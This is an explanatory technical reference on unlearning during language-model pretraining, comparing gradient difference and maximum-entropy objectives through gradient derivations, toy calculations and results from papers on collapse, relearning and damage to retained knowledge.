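# Unlearning during pretraining: gradient difference, maximum entropy and their effects on capabilities and learning

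## What does it mean to unlearn something during pretraining?

Unlearning during pretraining is a way to keep a language model from learning about a chosen subject, by training it against text on that subject while it is still learning everything else. Two older approaches are filtering, which leaves the text out of the training data, and post-hoc unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Developers worry mostly about knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, though researchers often experiment on a harmless stand-in such as medicine.

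### How a language model picks up knowledge

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of ordinary text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions at every position.

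The correction needs a score. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

L = −log p(actual next token | the text before it).

Suppose a model reads "insulin comes from the" and gives the actual next word, "pancreas", a probability of 20 per cent. The loss, which is lower for better predictions, is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. At 90 per cent it would be about 0.1. A model that gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

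Calculus then gives the gradient of the loss: the direction in which to change all the weights so that the loss rises fastest. A training update takes a small step the opposite way,

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each update averages over a batch of many tokens. The largest models that Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained had 1.03 billion parameters, saw about 20 tokens per parameter and took 327,680 tokens per batch, which comes to some 63,000 updates. By current standards these are small models.

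A model learns about the pancreas through weight adjustments that make many predictions slightly better, rather than by having facts entered directly. The same weights also help it predict sentences on other subjects, which makes the knowledge hard to remove later.

Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure after pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to teach it what its developer left out.

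### Why a developer might want knowledge to be absent

A company that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse, screen requests and cut off accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can't control what people do with them. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, complains in *Deep Ignorance* that most work on the problem retrofits safeguards designed for private models, and that fine-tuning trivially bypasses these safeguards, sometimes by accident. The group instead starts by removing the worrying data before pretraining.

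Anthropic, which keeps its model weights private, also filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It said such content can be hard to remove fully after training without harming the model's other abilities.

A 2024 post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, reports a test in which experimenters retrained supposedly unlearned models and then asked them held-out questions. No unlearning technique came close to halving the accuracy on those questions. The post concludes that the methods of the time were much more like refusal training than like removing information.

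*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration, in an experiment on "oracle matching". One member of the team later singled it out, in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, as the experiment to understand. The team trained a reference model on both wanted and unwanted data, and an oracle on the wanted data alone. They then trained the reference model and a freshly initialised network to copy the oracle's outputs until each behaved almost identically to it. Finally, they fine-tuned all three on the unwanted data. The original reference model quickly regained the unwanted capability, while the oracle and the fresh network learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate.

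So two models can give the same answers and differ greatly in how quickly they relearn. The post attributes this to most unlearning methods barely changing the weights, which leaves the structure behind the capability in place, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it. Its author suspects that no low-compute post-hoc method will withstand a determined adversary, and that a model resists relearning only if it never learned the material or was damaged enough to destroy the structure. This is one researcher's intuition, and the post gives no formal argument for the mechanism. But it suggests that timing might matter, because an objective that only hides a capability in a finished model could keep the structure from forming if the developer applied it from early in training.

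### Four things to do with a harmful token

Suppose a classifier has marked the text in the pretraining corpus that belongs to the target domain, the knowledge the developer doesn't want the model to have. When the model reaches a marked token during pretraining, the developer has a choice of loss. In the table, L is the ordinary loss from above, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly the prediction spreads over the possible tokens.

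| Treatment | Loss on the marked token | What training rewards there |
|---|---|---|
| Learn it | +L | More probability on the token that really comes next |
| Skip it | 0 | Nothing: the token's own loss produces no update |
| Push away from it | −L | Less probability on the token that really comes next |
| Train towards uniform guessing | log V − H | Equal probability on every token in the vocabulary |

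The first three rows are one formula with a different number in it. Write the training loss as

total loss = (sum of L over retained text) + λ × (sum of L over target-domain text).

With λ = 1, this is ordinary pretraining. With λ = 0, the target-domain term vanishes, which amounts to filtering out that text. With λ = −1, the sign of the gradient flips on target-domain text, so an update that would have made "pancreas" more likely now makes it less likely. Deliberately raising the loss like this is called gradient ascent, and combining ascent on target-domain text with ordinary training on the rest is called gradient difference, or GradDiff. The developer can choose other negative values of λ to make the ascent weaker or stronger.

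Uniform guessing changes the target as well as the sign, so it does not fit on that line. Gradient ascent makes the observed token less likely but doesn't specify which tokens should become more likely. Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, specifies that all tokens should be equally likely. Its loss reaches a minimum of zero when "pancreas", "piano" and every other token have probability 1/V, whereas −L has no minimum.

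The 2024 post on information removal also suggests rewriting documents to contain false facts and adding them to the pretraining mix, in the hope that the model could no longer tell the true version from the invented ones. In the table's terms, this is ordinary learning, with +L on a token the developer has altered.

Most filters skip whole documents, so a long article can be left out because of a few paragraphs. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filter single tokens instead, and report the same reduction in unwanted capabilities with less harm to the wanted ones. A developer who sets the loss on a marked token to zero can leave the token in the text, where it still serves as context for the tokens after it, or replace it with a blank marker, as Glarou and Jaggi did in the version they used for comparison.

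Setting the loss to zero on the marked text does not guarantee that the model stays ignorant of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives the model no explicit signal about how to behave on the target domain, so its behaviour there depends on what it learns from the remaining text. That text can still teach some medicine, because the classifier misses some medical documents and a good biology text covers some medicine too. Glarou and Jaggi therefore use part of the discarded material as negative examples. They removed the documents ranked most medical, up to 20 per cent of the corpus by tokens, and drew the negative examples from the top 5 per cent.

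Labelling mistakes do more harm when the developer pushes the model away from marked pages than when the developer filters them out. If the classifier wrongly marks a page on plant cells, filtering only removes one useful page from the training data, while applying −L trains the model against that page. Glarou and Jaggi set the narrower cut for that reason. On their test documents, 94 per cent of what it selected was medical, but it caught only about half of the medical documents.

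### Where the proposal came from

Researchers had already used gradient difference and maximum entropy to edit finished models. Lee and colleagues used both, along with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which steers a model's internal activations on target-domain text towards a random vector. They then used distillation, training a freshly initialised "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of the unlearned "teacher". The student does not inherit the teacher's weights and is harder to retrain on the unwanted material.

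The team posted a summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 13 June 2025. In the comments under *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a reader suggested that using GradDiff or MaxEnt during pretraining "might be a really powerful technique". The replies call him Fabien, and he is almost certainly Fabien Roger, a safety researcher who writes short posts on the same network of forums under the title *Fabien's Shortform*.

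Roger asked what distillation from an unlearned teacher adds to filtering. As he understands it, an RMU model approximately follows the rule of producing noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise behaving as before. A student distilled from it therefore trains on noise where the text looks harmful and on the original model's predictions everywhere else. The alternative is to use a low-compute classifier to skip the harmful tokens and distil from the original model on the rest. The two methods differ only on the harmful tokens, where the first student trains on noise and the second doesn't train at all.

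If the noise contributes something of its own, then a developer does not need an unlearned teacher to get it. The developer can write it straight into the pretraining loss. When a member of the team asked what he meant, Roger answered with one line for the gradient-difference case. With NTP for the next-token prediction loss, it amounts to

loss = −NTP if the token is harmful, otherwise NTP,

in place of the filtering rule

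loss = 0 if the token is harmful, otherwise NTP.

These are the λ = −1 and λ = 0 cases. He did not spell out the MaxEnt version, but it follows from replacing −NTP with the last row of the table.

Roger offered this as a conjecture that holds only "to the extent that" training on noise matters, and he cited no experiment in which it did. He was only about 60 per cent confident that distilling from an RMU model would be roughly the same as filtering and then distilling, and he said he had no great hypothesis for what GradDiff does mechanistically.

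The team's reply disputed the claim that the two recipes agree on harmless text. Suppose the unwanted fact is that a company has a data centre in one city, and a harmless sentence mentions its other data centre, in a second city. A teacher that has learned both locations will give some probability to each city when it predicts the place name. A student that copies those probabilities learns the unwanted fact from a sentence that no filter would have caught. On this view, an unlearned teacher's advantage comes from many small differences on harmless text, and the noise on harmful text may contribute little.

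The objection is good against filtering followed by distillation, but weaker against Roger's suggestion, because ordinary pretraining has no teacher. The target at each position is the token in the text, and a sentence about the second city names only that city. The exchange leaves open whether −L achieves anything that 0 does not, and nobody in the thread had tested this.

### What an experiment has to measure

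The first quantity is how much of the target-domain knowledge is missing. An experimenter can measure the model's loss on target-domain text that it never saw in training, or its loss on the correct answers to exam questions. Oracle matching shows that this is not enough, because a model may perform badly today and recover after a few updates. So Glarou and Jaggi also tried to restore the knowledge, as an adversary would. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical text, and counted how many tokens it took for the model's loss there to equal that of a model pretrained on unfiltered data. The rest of this reference calls that count tokens to parity. A higher count means that the knowledge takes more fine-tuning to restore, but does not show that it is gone.

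The other quantity is how much unlearning harms the rest of the model's abilities. It matters because a network that outputs noise on every subject would also be ignorant of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tracked general loss, the prediction loss on held-out text that the developer wants the model to handle well. They looked separately at biology, the retained domain closest to medicine, where they expected spillover. A fair comparison holds general loss roughly equal and measures which method makes the target domain harder to learn.

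The first worry in the 2025 thread was also about side effects. Another commenter, who had no reference to hand, recalled that someone had already tried unlearning during pretraining and found that it disrupted overall capabilities or made learning harder.

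## What do the two objectives do to a model's predictions?

The last thing a language model computes before its probabilities is a list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. With z_v for the logit of token v, the model's probability for that token is

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Gradient ascent and maximum entropy both work by moving the logits on target-domain text. They move different ones, and only maximum entropy has a point at which it stops.

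### The push on a single prediction

Call the token that really comes next y. Gradient ascent minimises log p_y, the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. The gradient with respect to the logit of token v is

1[v = y] − p_v,

where 1[v = y] equals 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. A training step moves each logit against its gradient. Ascent therefore lowers the observed token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability which that token already has.

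Maximum entropy minimises log V − H, where V is the size of the vocabulary and H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v is the entropy of the prediction. Its gradient is

p_v (log p_v + H).

The bracket is positive for any token with a probability above exp(−H), a weighted geometric mean of the predicted probabilities. A step lowers the logits of those tokens and raises the rest. The formula does not contain the observed token y, so although maximum entropy needs medical text to supply the context, the loss does not depend on which word follows.

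Suppose only four words can follow "insulin comes from the". The table uses invented probabilities to show how strongly each objective raises or lowers each logit, first while the right answer is still the most likely and then after "liver" has become more likely.

| Next word | Probability at first | Ascent | Maximum entropy | Probability later | Ascent | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
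| pancreas | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.14 |
| liver | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0.70 | +0.70 | −0.39 |
| kidney | 0.08 | +0.08 | +0.13 | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| piano | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

The two objectives have similar effects at first. Later, gradient ascent pushes "pancreas" down three times as hard as before, although the word is already unlikely, and it raises "liver", already the most likely word, more than any other. By then, maximum entropy now lowers "liver" and has started to bring "pancreas" back up.

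*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reversed loss may only move probability from one word to a closely related one, leaving the prediction as sharply peaked as before. The loss on the correct word can't reveal this, because it depends only on that word's probability. The margin used in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can. It is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely other token. The margin is zero for a uniform prediction and very negative when the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong word such as "liver". It has no lower limit.

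The ascent loss has no lower limit either, because log p_y keeps falling as p_y approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that a model can keep increasing its prediction loss by lowering the observed token's logit or by raising the others. The gradient on the observed token's logit grows in size from 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 to 0.99 when it is 0.01, and stays close to 1 as the probability falls further. Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, objects that this is backwards, because the correction is weakest for the answers the model predicts most confidently.

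At the level of the logits, the strength of the ascent push is 1 − p_y, which never exceeds 1, so a single step can't explode there. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradient as (1/p_y)∇p_y and attributes excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p_y, which grows without limit. But ∇p_y shrinks along with p_y, and the two effects cancel at the logits. Ascent does keep pushing at nearly full strength for as long as training lasts, and the weights can still grow uncontrollably as a result. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves, for a simpler kind of network than a transformer, that the logits become large as ascent drives the loss towards its maximum, and that weights and gradients can diverge.

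The maximum entropy loss never exceeds log V, and its gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform. The gradient also becomes very small when the model is almost certain. For example, if one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of 0.999 and the rest share the remainder equally, the gradient on the leading logit has a magnitude of only about 0.018 under maximum entropy, compared with 0.001 under gradient ascent on that token's loss.

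A slightly different loss would push with a strength of 0.999 in the same situation. The difference comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ_v a_v log(a_v / b_v).

The loss depends on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. If the model's prediction comes first, KL(p‖uniform) equals log V − H, which is the maximum entropy loss. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) derives it this way, and Glarou and Jaggi use the same direction. If the uniform distribution comes first, the loss amounts to cross-entropy against a target that gives every token a probability of 1/V. Its gradient is p_v − 1/V, which is strong when the prediction is confident. This loss grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero.

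Papers that use other targets also differ in whether they put the model or the target first. *Unilogit* (2025), which trains a model towards an edited version of its own prediction, puts the model first. Yang puts the target first. Zhai and colleagues put a frozen reference model first, but they use that term only to preserve predictions on ordinary words and use a different loss for forgetting.

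### Starting from an untrained network

Yuan and colleagues aimed at uniform guessing because they were editing finished models and wanted a clear description of ignorance. The usual standard is a model retrained without the unwanted text, but they argue that nobody can predict how such a model will behave. As a stand-in for one, they tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on facts about some invented authors but not others. They asked this model about the authors it had never seen, and GPT-4o judged its answers to 74 per cent of the questions to be hallucinations. They therefore chose a randomly initialised network as their target, because it contains no knowledge of the text and guesses more or less evenly.

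At the start of pretraining, a model's predictions are already close to the uniform distribution that maximum entropy aims for. An untrained network with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives every token a probability of about 0.00002. The maximum entropy gradient multiplies this probability by a bracketed term that is also close to zero, so the gradient is almost zero. By contrast, gradient ascent pushes down the observed token's logit with a gradient of about 0.99998 from the first step.

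The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, complicates this contrast. AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a small gradient can still produce a normal-sized weight change. Glarou and Jaggi also started their maximum entropy run 5 per cent of the way through pretraining, when the model had already learned something. Language models at that stage predict mainly from how often words and short phrases occur.

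Both objectives first affect this early knowledge. A model that has learned only word frequencies gives "the" and "of" high probability in medical text, as in any other text, and maximum entropy flattens those predictions before the model has any medical knowledge to remove. Ascent also acts on common words. Averaged over a batch, its downward push on a token equals the token's frequency in the medical text minus the probability the model gives it, so at the very start the push is largest for "the". Ordinary pretraining meanwhile pushes the same words up. The balance between the two depends on how much context the medical and ordinary text share.

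### When retained and target text share a context

The calculation below is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are made up, and none of the papers reports it as a result.

Suppose that the same preceding words occur in both kinds of text. A fraction f of the occurrences come from target-domain text, where the next token follows a distribution q. The remaining 1 − f come from retained text, where it follows r. Let λ be the weight on target-domain text, as in the earlier formula for the total loss. The average loss in this context is then

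−Σ_v c_v log p_v, where c_v = (1 − f) r_v + λ f q_v.

If no c_v is negative, and they are not all zero, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to them:

p_v = c_v / Σ_u c_u.

For gradient difference, p_v is therefore proportional to (1 − f) r_v − |λ| f q_v. If any c_v is negative, pushing that token's probability towards zero reduces the loss without limit, so there is no optimum.

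In this example, there are three possible next tokens, with r = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), q = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and f = 0.1. The third token is the medical one, which is the most likely continuation in medical text and the least likely in retained text.

| Treatment of the target-domain text | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (λ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Filtering (λ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
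| Gradient difference (λ = −1) | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| Stronger gradient difference (λ = −2) | no finite optimum | no finite optimum | no finite optimum |
| Cross-entropy to a uniform target | 0.573 | 0.303 | 0.123 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.576 | 0.308 | 0.116 |

Ordinary training mixes the two distributions, and filtering leaves only the retained one. With λ = −1 the result can be rewritten as

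p_v = r_v + 0.125 (r_v − q_v).

Gradient difference takes the prediction that filtering would produce and moves it further from the medical one. At the optimum, words that are equally likely in medical and non-medical text have exactly the probability that filtering would give them, because ordinary training fully offsets the push from gradient ascent. These include words like "the" and "of", which seemed likely to be damaged first, although noisy steps during training may still disturb them.

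The move still makes the model's predictions on retained text worse. The third token comes next in 10 per cent of the retained cases, and the model now gives it a quarter of the probability it should. Its average loss on retained text in this context rises by about 0.07.

With λ = −2, the third token's coefficient is 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, and the optimum disappears. In general, a coefficient turns negative once |λ| exceeds (1 − f) r_v / (f q_v), which is about 1.3 for this token. The limit is much lower for more distinctive words. If a term appears once in a million tokens of retained text and once in ten thousand tokens of medical text, in a context where 5 per cent of the occurrences are medical, the limit is 0.19, so λ = −1 is well past it. I expect the same is true for most of the vocabulary a developer wants to suppress.

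In those cases nothing in the loss stops the ascent, so the outcome depends on how many suppression steps the developer takes and how large they are.

The last two rows of the table depend on the example having only three tokens. Uniform guessing gives each of them a third of the probability, so both uniform objectives leave the third token above its filtered value of 0.10. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives each token 0.00002, and both objectives would lower the third token to about 0.09 and reduce the other two plausible tokens as well. The lost probability would go to thousands of tokens that fit neither kind of text. It would be a tenth of the total under cross-entropy to a uniform target and about a fifth under maximum entropy. So in a shared context, gradient difference moves probability away from typically medical tokens, while the uniform objectives spread it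 across the whole vocabulary.

This harm to retained text would not occur if the model could always distinguish the two kinds of text. Each context would then belong to only one kind, with f at 0 or 1, so the model could keep its normal predictions for retained text and fail only on medicine.

### From one context to a whole network

Real contexts are rarely identical, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that its loss acts directly on only a few logits in one context, but the resulting weight update can still change other logits through the shared parameters.

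Wang and colleagues measure this spillover with a dot product of gradients. If a developer takes a small step on an unlearning loss L_u, the loss on retained text, L_r, changes by approximately

−η ∇L_r · ∇L_u,

where η is the learning rate. A negative dot product therefore means harm. For ascent, L_u is the target-domain loss L_t with its sign reversed, so the change becomes +η ∇L_r · ∇L_t. This product is positive when a step that improved the model's medicine would also have improved its predictions on retained text. In other words, to a first approximation, ascent on medicine harms biology by as much as learning medicine would have helped it. The approximation holds for one small step of plain gradient descent and becomes rougher with optimisers such as AdamW, but it explains why the closest retained domain should suffer most.

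Yin and colleagues found that in TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, about 44 per cent of the two-word sequences in the material to be forgotten also occurred in the material to be kept. They argue that training on the retained material keeps the probability of the forgotten answers above a floor, much as retained text holds the third token at 0.025 in the example above. They give an argument for this floor when the loss's push fades as a token becomes unlikely, but they have to assume it for gradient difference, whose push doesn't fade. The shared-context formula suggests a reason, since the floor exists only while the token's coefficient stays positive.

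Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining, a model's representations for medical predictions are not yet distinct enough from those for everything else, so ascent may disrupt features that many subjects need. They offer this as one possible explanation for their results on start times, but they did not examine the representations. If they are right, unlearning during pretraining has a drawback that editing a finished model does not, because the developer starts suppressing medical predictions before the model has learned to distinguish them from others.

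### Losses that know when to stop

Several variants are based on ascent or maximum entropy but limit how far they push the model's predictions. In the table, z̄ is the mean logit over the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

| Variant | Loss on one token | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated ascent | max(log p_y, −log V) | When p_y falls below 1/V |
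| Local entropy | Mean of (z_v − z̄)² over the K largest logits | When those logits all equal z̄ |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | KL(p‖t), where t resets the observed token to 1/V | When p_y equals 1/V |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p_y) | Fades as p_y approaches 0 |
| Clamped entropy | max(0, τ log V − H) | When H reaches τ log V |

All five losses have a lower bound, so a shared context always has an optimum, even at strengths where plain ascent has none. The losses don't help the model separate medical contexts from the rest.

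Truncated ascent is the smallest change to ascent. It behaves the same way until the observed token is less likely than under uniform guessing, and then stops training on that token. An untrained network is already close to that threshold, so truncated ascent has little effect at first.

Zhai and colleagues proposed local entropy because they reasoned that a model's output depends on a few likely tokens, so flattening the entire vocabulary is wasteful. Their version pulls the largest logits towards a fixed constant. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to select which logits to pull, and acts only on the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase. Glarou and Jaggi adapted it for pretraining by pulling the 5,000 largest logits towards the mean and reselecting them at every suppression step.

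Uniform-target self-distillation comes from *Unilogit*. It edits the model's current prediction so that the observed token has a probability of 1/V, rescales the other tokens' probabilities so that the total is 1, and trains the model towards the result. The other tokens keep their relative odds, so "liver" can still gain most of the probability that "pancreas" loses, as it does under ascent. But the loss stops lowering the probability of "pancreas" at 1/V, and raises it if it falls below that.

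Unlikelihood reverses the pattern that Yang criticised in ascent. Its push on the observed token's logit equals p_y, so it is strongest when the model gives that token a high probability and fades as the token becomes unlikely. Yang's own loss removes the observed token from the model's prediction, rescales the remaining probabilities and trains the model towards the result. Simple algebra shows that this loss has the same gradient as unlikelihood. Wang and colleagues similarly weaken the push on unlikely tokens by multiplying each token's ascent loss by a power of its probability. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) instead uses an inverted hinge loss, which compares the observed token's probability with that of the most likely alternative.

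Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, argue that maximum entropy keeps adjusting predictions that are already nearly uniform, which brings no benefit and disturbs representations the model also uses for retained text. Their clamped entropy objective makes the gradient exactly zero once the entropy is high enough. The unclamped gradient is already tiny by then, so the clamp might make little difference with plain gradient descent. It could matter more with an optimiser from the Adam family, such as the one they use for their forgetting steps, because these optimisers rescale gradients and can turn persistent small ones into sizeable updates.

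## Why was damage to general ability expected?

Unlearning with gradient ascent or maximum entropy often badly damaged finished models. Anyone who wanted to use the same objectives during pretraining had to explain why the result would be different.

### Collapse under gradient ascent

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the failure catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious author biographies. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of the biographies and then try to make it forget some, in this case 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues first ran gradient ascent alone, with no training on retained text.

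The model's utility, which is its performance on other tasks, quickly fell to zero. Its forget quality, which is how closely it resembles a model retrained without the data on the chosen authors, improved briefly and then fell as well, because gradient ascent kept changing the model after it had come closest to the retrained one. By the end, the model was producing gibberish.

They explain the speed of the collapse with a toy classifier that scores each label by multiplying the input x by that label's weights. Gradient ascent's updates stay at nearly full size even after the model has forgotten an example, so each step moves the correct label's weights by about ηx. Divergence can therefore be as fast as linear in the number of steps.

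Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the push fade. Its loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the model's current probability for the unwanted answer, p₀ is the original model's probability for it, and β controls how soon the push fades. With β = 1, the push starts at full strength and drops to about 2 per cent of it when p is a hundredth of p₀. Zhang and colleagues prove that this diverges exponentially more slowly than ascent. There is no finished model to supply p₀ at the start of pretraining, so the remedy does not carry over directly.

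Gradient difference is less likely to damage general ability than gradient ascent alone, but Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave gibberish answers even when ascent was combined with training on retained text.

Wang and colleagues later measured the damage at each step, using the dot product of gradients described earlier. They ran ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps on the same 5 per cent TOFU task. The harm to retained data was similar in size and timing to the removal of the target data, and both were greatest between steps 20 and 40. Each step then had less effect, but the model had not recovered, because the harm accumulates. The shallow layers, nearest the input, suffered most, and Wang and colleagues believe that these layers hold general knowledge. They also found that ascent could remove more than it damaged if its extent was well controlled, which suggests that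 much of the harm comes from running ascent too far.

### Why ascent on one set of data hurts another

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the examples to be forgotten and the examples to be kept are statistically dependent, so a developer can't lower performance on the first set without affecting the second. They count a method as failing if it produces a model far from the retrained one.

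The simplest case is a forget set chosen at random. The retrained model has never seen those examples, so they are just like fresh test data to it, and its accuracy on them should be about the same as its test accuracy. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²),

where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, a gap of 5 percentage points or more has a probability of at most 1.3 per cent. A method that drives accuracy on those examples well below test accuracy is therefore moving away from the retrained model, and it will probably harm test accuracy too.

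Medical text is not a random sample of a corpus, so the next case matters more. It uses logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1, from a weighted sum of features. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues replace the usual logistic loss with an exponential one that is easier to solve, and add a penalty on large weights. They make two assumptions:

- The examples fall into groups that use separate features, so examples in different groups have nothing in common.
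- Whenever an example has a non-zero value x for a feature, yx = 1. All the examples in a group therefore push that feature's weight w in the same direction, and each has a loss of e^(−w).

For a single feature, the whole problem then reduces to minimising

A e^(−w) + (κ/2) w²,

where κ is the strength of the penalty. The value of A depends on how common the feature is. Let r be the share of retained examples that have it, q the share of forget examples that have it, and φ the fraction of all the data that the developer wants to forget. The three ways of training give

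- original model: A = (1 − φ) r + φ q
- retrained model: A = r
- descent on retained data with ascent on the forget set: A = r − q.

Setting the slope to zero gives w e^w = A/κ. The solution is w = W(A/κ), where W is the Lambert function, and w increases with A as long as A is positive.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with 900 examples to keep, 100 to forget and κ = 0.1. One feature is common everywhere and the other is typical of the forget set. The table leaves out a third group, which accounts for the remaining examples.

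| | Common feature | Medical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of retained examples, r | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Share of forget examples, q | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Weight in the original model | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| Weight after retraining | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Weight after descent-ascent | 0.85 | no resting point |
| Weight with ascent at a tenth of the strength | 1.29 | −0.49 |

Retraining raises the weight of the common feature slightly, because the feature is a little more common in the data that remain. Descent-ascent lowers the weight a lot, so every step takes the model further from the retrained one than it was at the start. This happens only when the feature is less common in the forget set than in the retained data, but not too rare, which here means any q between about 0.05 and 0.5.

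In the extreme case, every example belongs to the same group. The original and retrained models then have the same weight, but the two terms of descent-ascent cancel, so its weight falls to zero. As the penalty κ shrinks, the gap between the descent-ascent weight and the weight of the other two models grows without limit.

Both retraining and ascent lower the weight of the medical feature, so here ascent moves in the right direction. But A is now negative, so nothing stops the weight from falling, just as gradient difference had no optimum once a token's coefficient turned negative. For a target domain such as medicine, the argument therefore shows that ascent can also damage features that medicine shares with everything else, but not that ascent fails to suppress medical knowledge.

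Real features overlap more than the first assumption allows, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also consider retained examples with features (1, ε) and forget examples with features (ε, 1), where ε sets how much the two kinds have in common. This case is closer to biology and medicine. The researchers couldn't solve it exactly, but in their numerical results, ascent moves away from the retrained model over a wide range of group sizes, and the range widens as the developer tries to forget a larger share of the data.

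They then ask whether training on the retained data afterwards would repair the damage. In a hand-built example with two parameters and 14 points, the developer wants the classifier to forget two of four identical points. Gradient ascent on those two cancels the training on the other two, so the classifier behaves as if all four had been removed. It settles on a boundary that misclassifies the two points it should have kept, and further training doesn't correct this. The example proves that damage can be permanent, although a two-parameter model has far fewer ways to escape a bad solution than a language model does.

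Their experiments on real networks used small image classifiers. For each method they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When they used ascent to make models forget just ten random images, some runs appeared to succeed, but a developer would have had to know in advance which learning rate to use and when to stop. On one forget set with more structure, some runs that alternated ascent and descent worked without breaking the model. Forgetting 0.2 per cent of the data this way took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

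### What the objectives cost finished language models

Results from recent tests are less uniform. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used gradient difference to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They asked about each fact directly, indirectly (without naming the disaster), and in reverse (giving the fact and asking which event it belonged to). They counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the rephrased questions revealed it.

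The next table shows how the results changed with the weight on the retained data. All figures are percentages. The first three columns give the share of facts the model had not unlearned, so lower is better. The last two give accuracy on facts it should have kept and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

| Retain weight | Known: direct or indirect | Known: reverse | Known: any question | Retained facts | MMLU |
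|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 56 | 8 | 60 | 47.4 | 57.9 |

With a retention weight of 2, the model forgot almost everything it was supposed to, but lost about six points on retained facts and one point on MMLU. This damage is real but far from a collapse. The result for a weight of 0.5 is odd, because less weight on retention should make a model forget more, yet the model forgot less than at 1 or 2. Differences of a few points between rows may not mean much.

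The choice of retained data mattered more than the weight given to it. Accuracy on retained facts fell to 45.2 per cent when Peleg and colleagues trained on a broad set of questions, and to 23.8 per cent when they used a narrower set, which had only direct questions about the disaster and retained questions on related topics. The broader set also had questions that resembled the forget questions in form, or used words like "Challenger" in other contexts. Gradient difference seems to damage whatever the retained data don't protect.

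The damage was also concentrated close to the target. In another test, the same model was made to forget four topics in sequence. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.0 to 57.2 per cent, but its average accuracy on the closest retained facts, such as other facts about the shuttle itself, fell from 44.0 to 17.3 per cent. A second model, Ministral-3-3B, fell from 38.7 to 12.0 per cent on those facts, while its MMLU score rose slightly.

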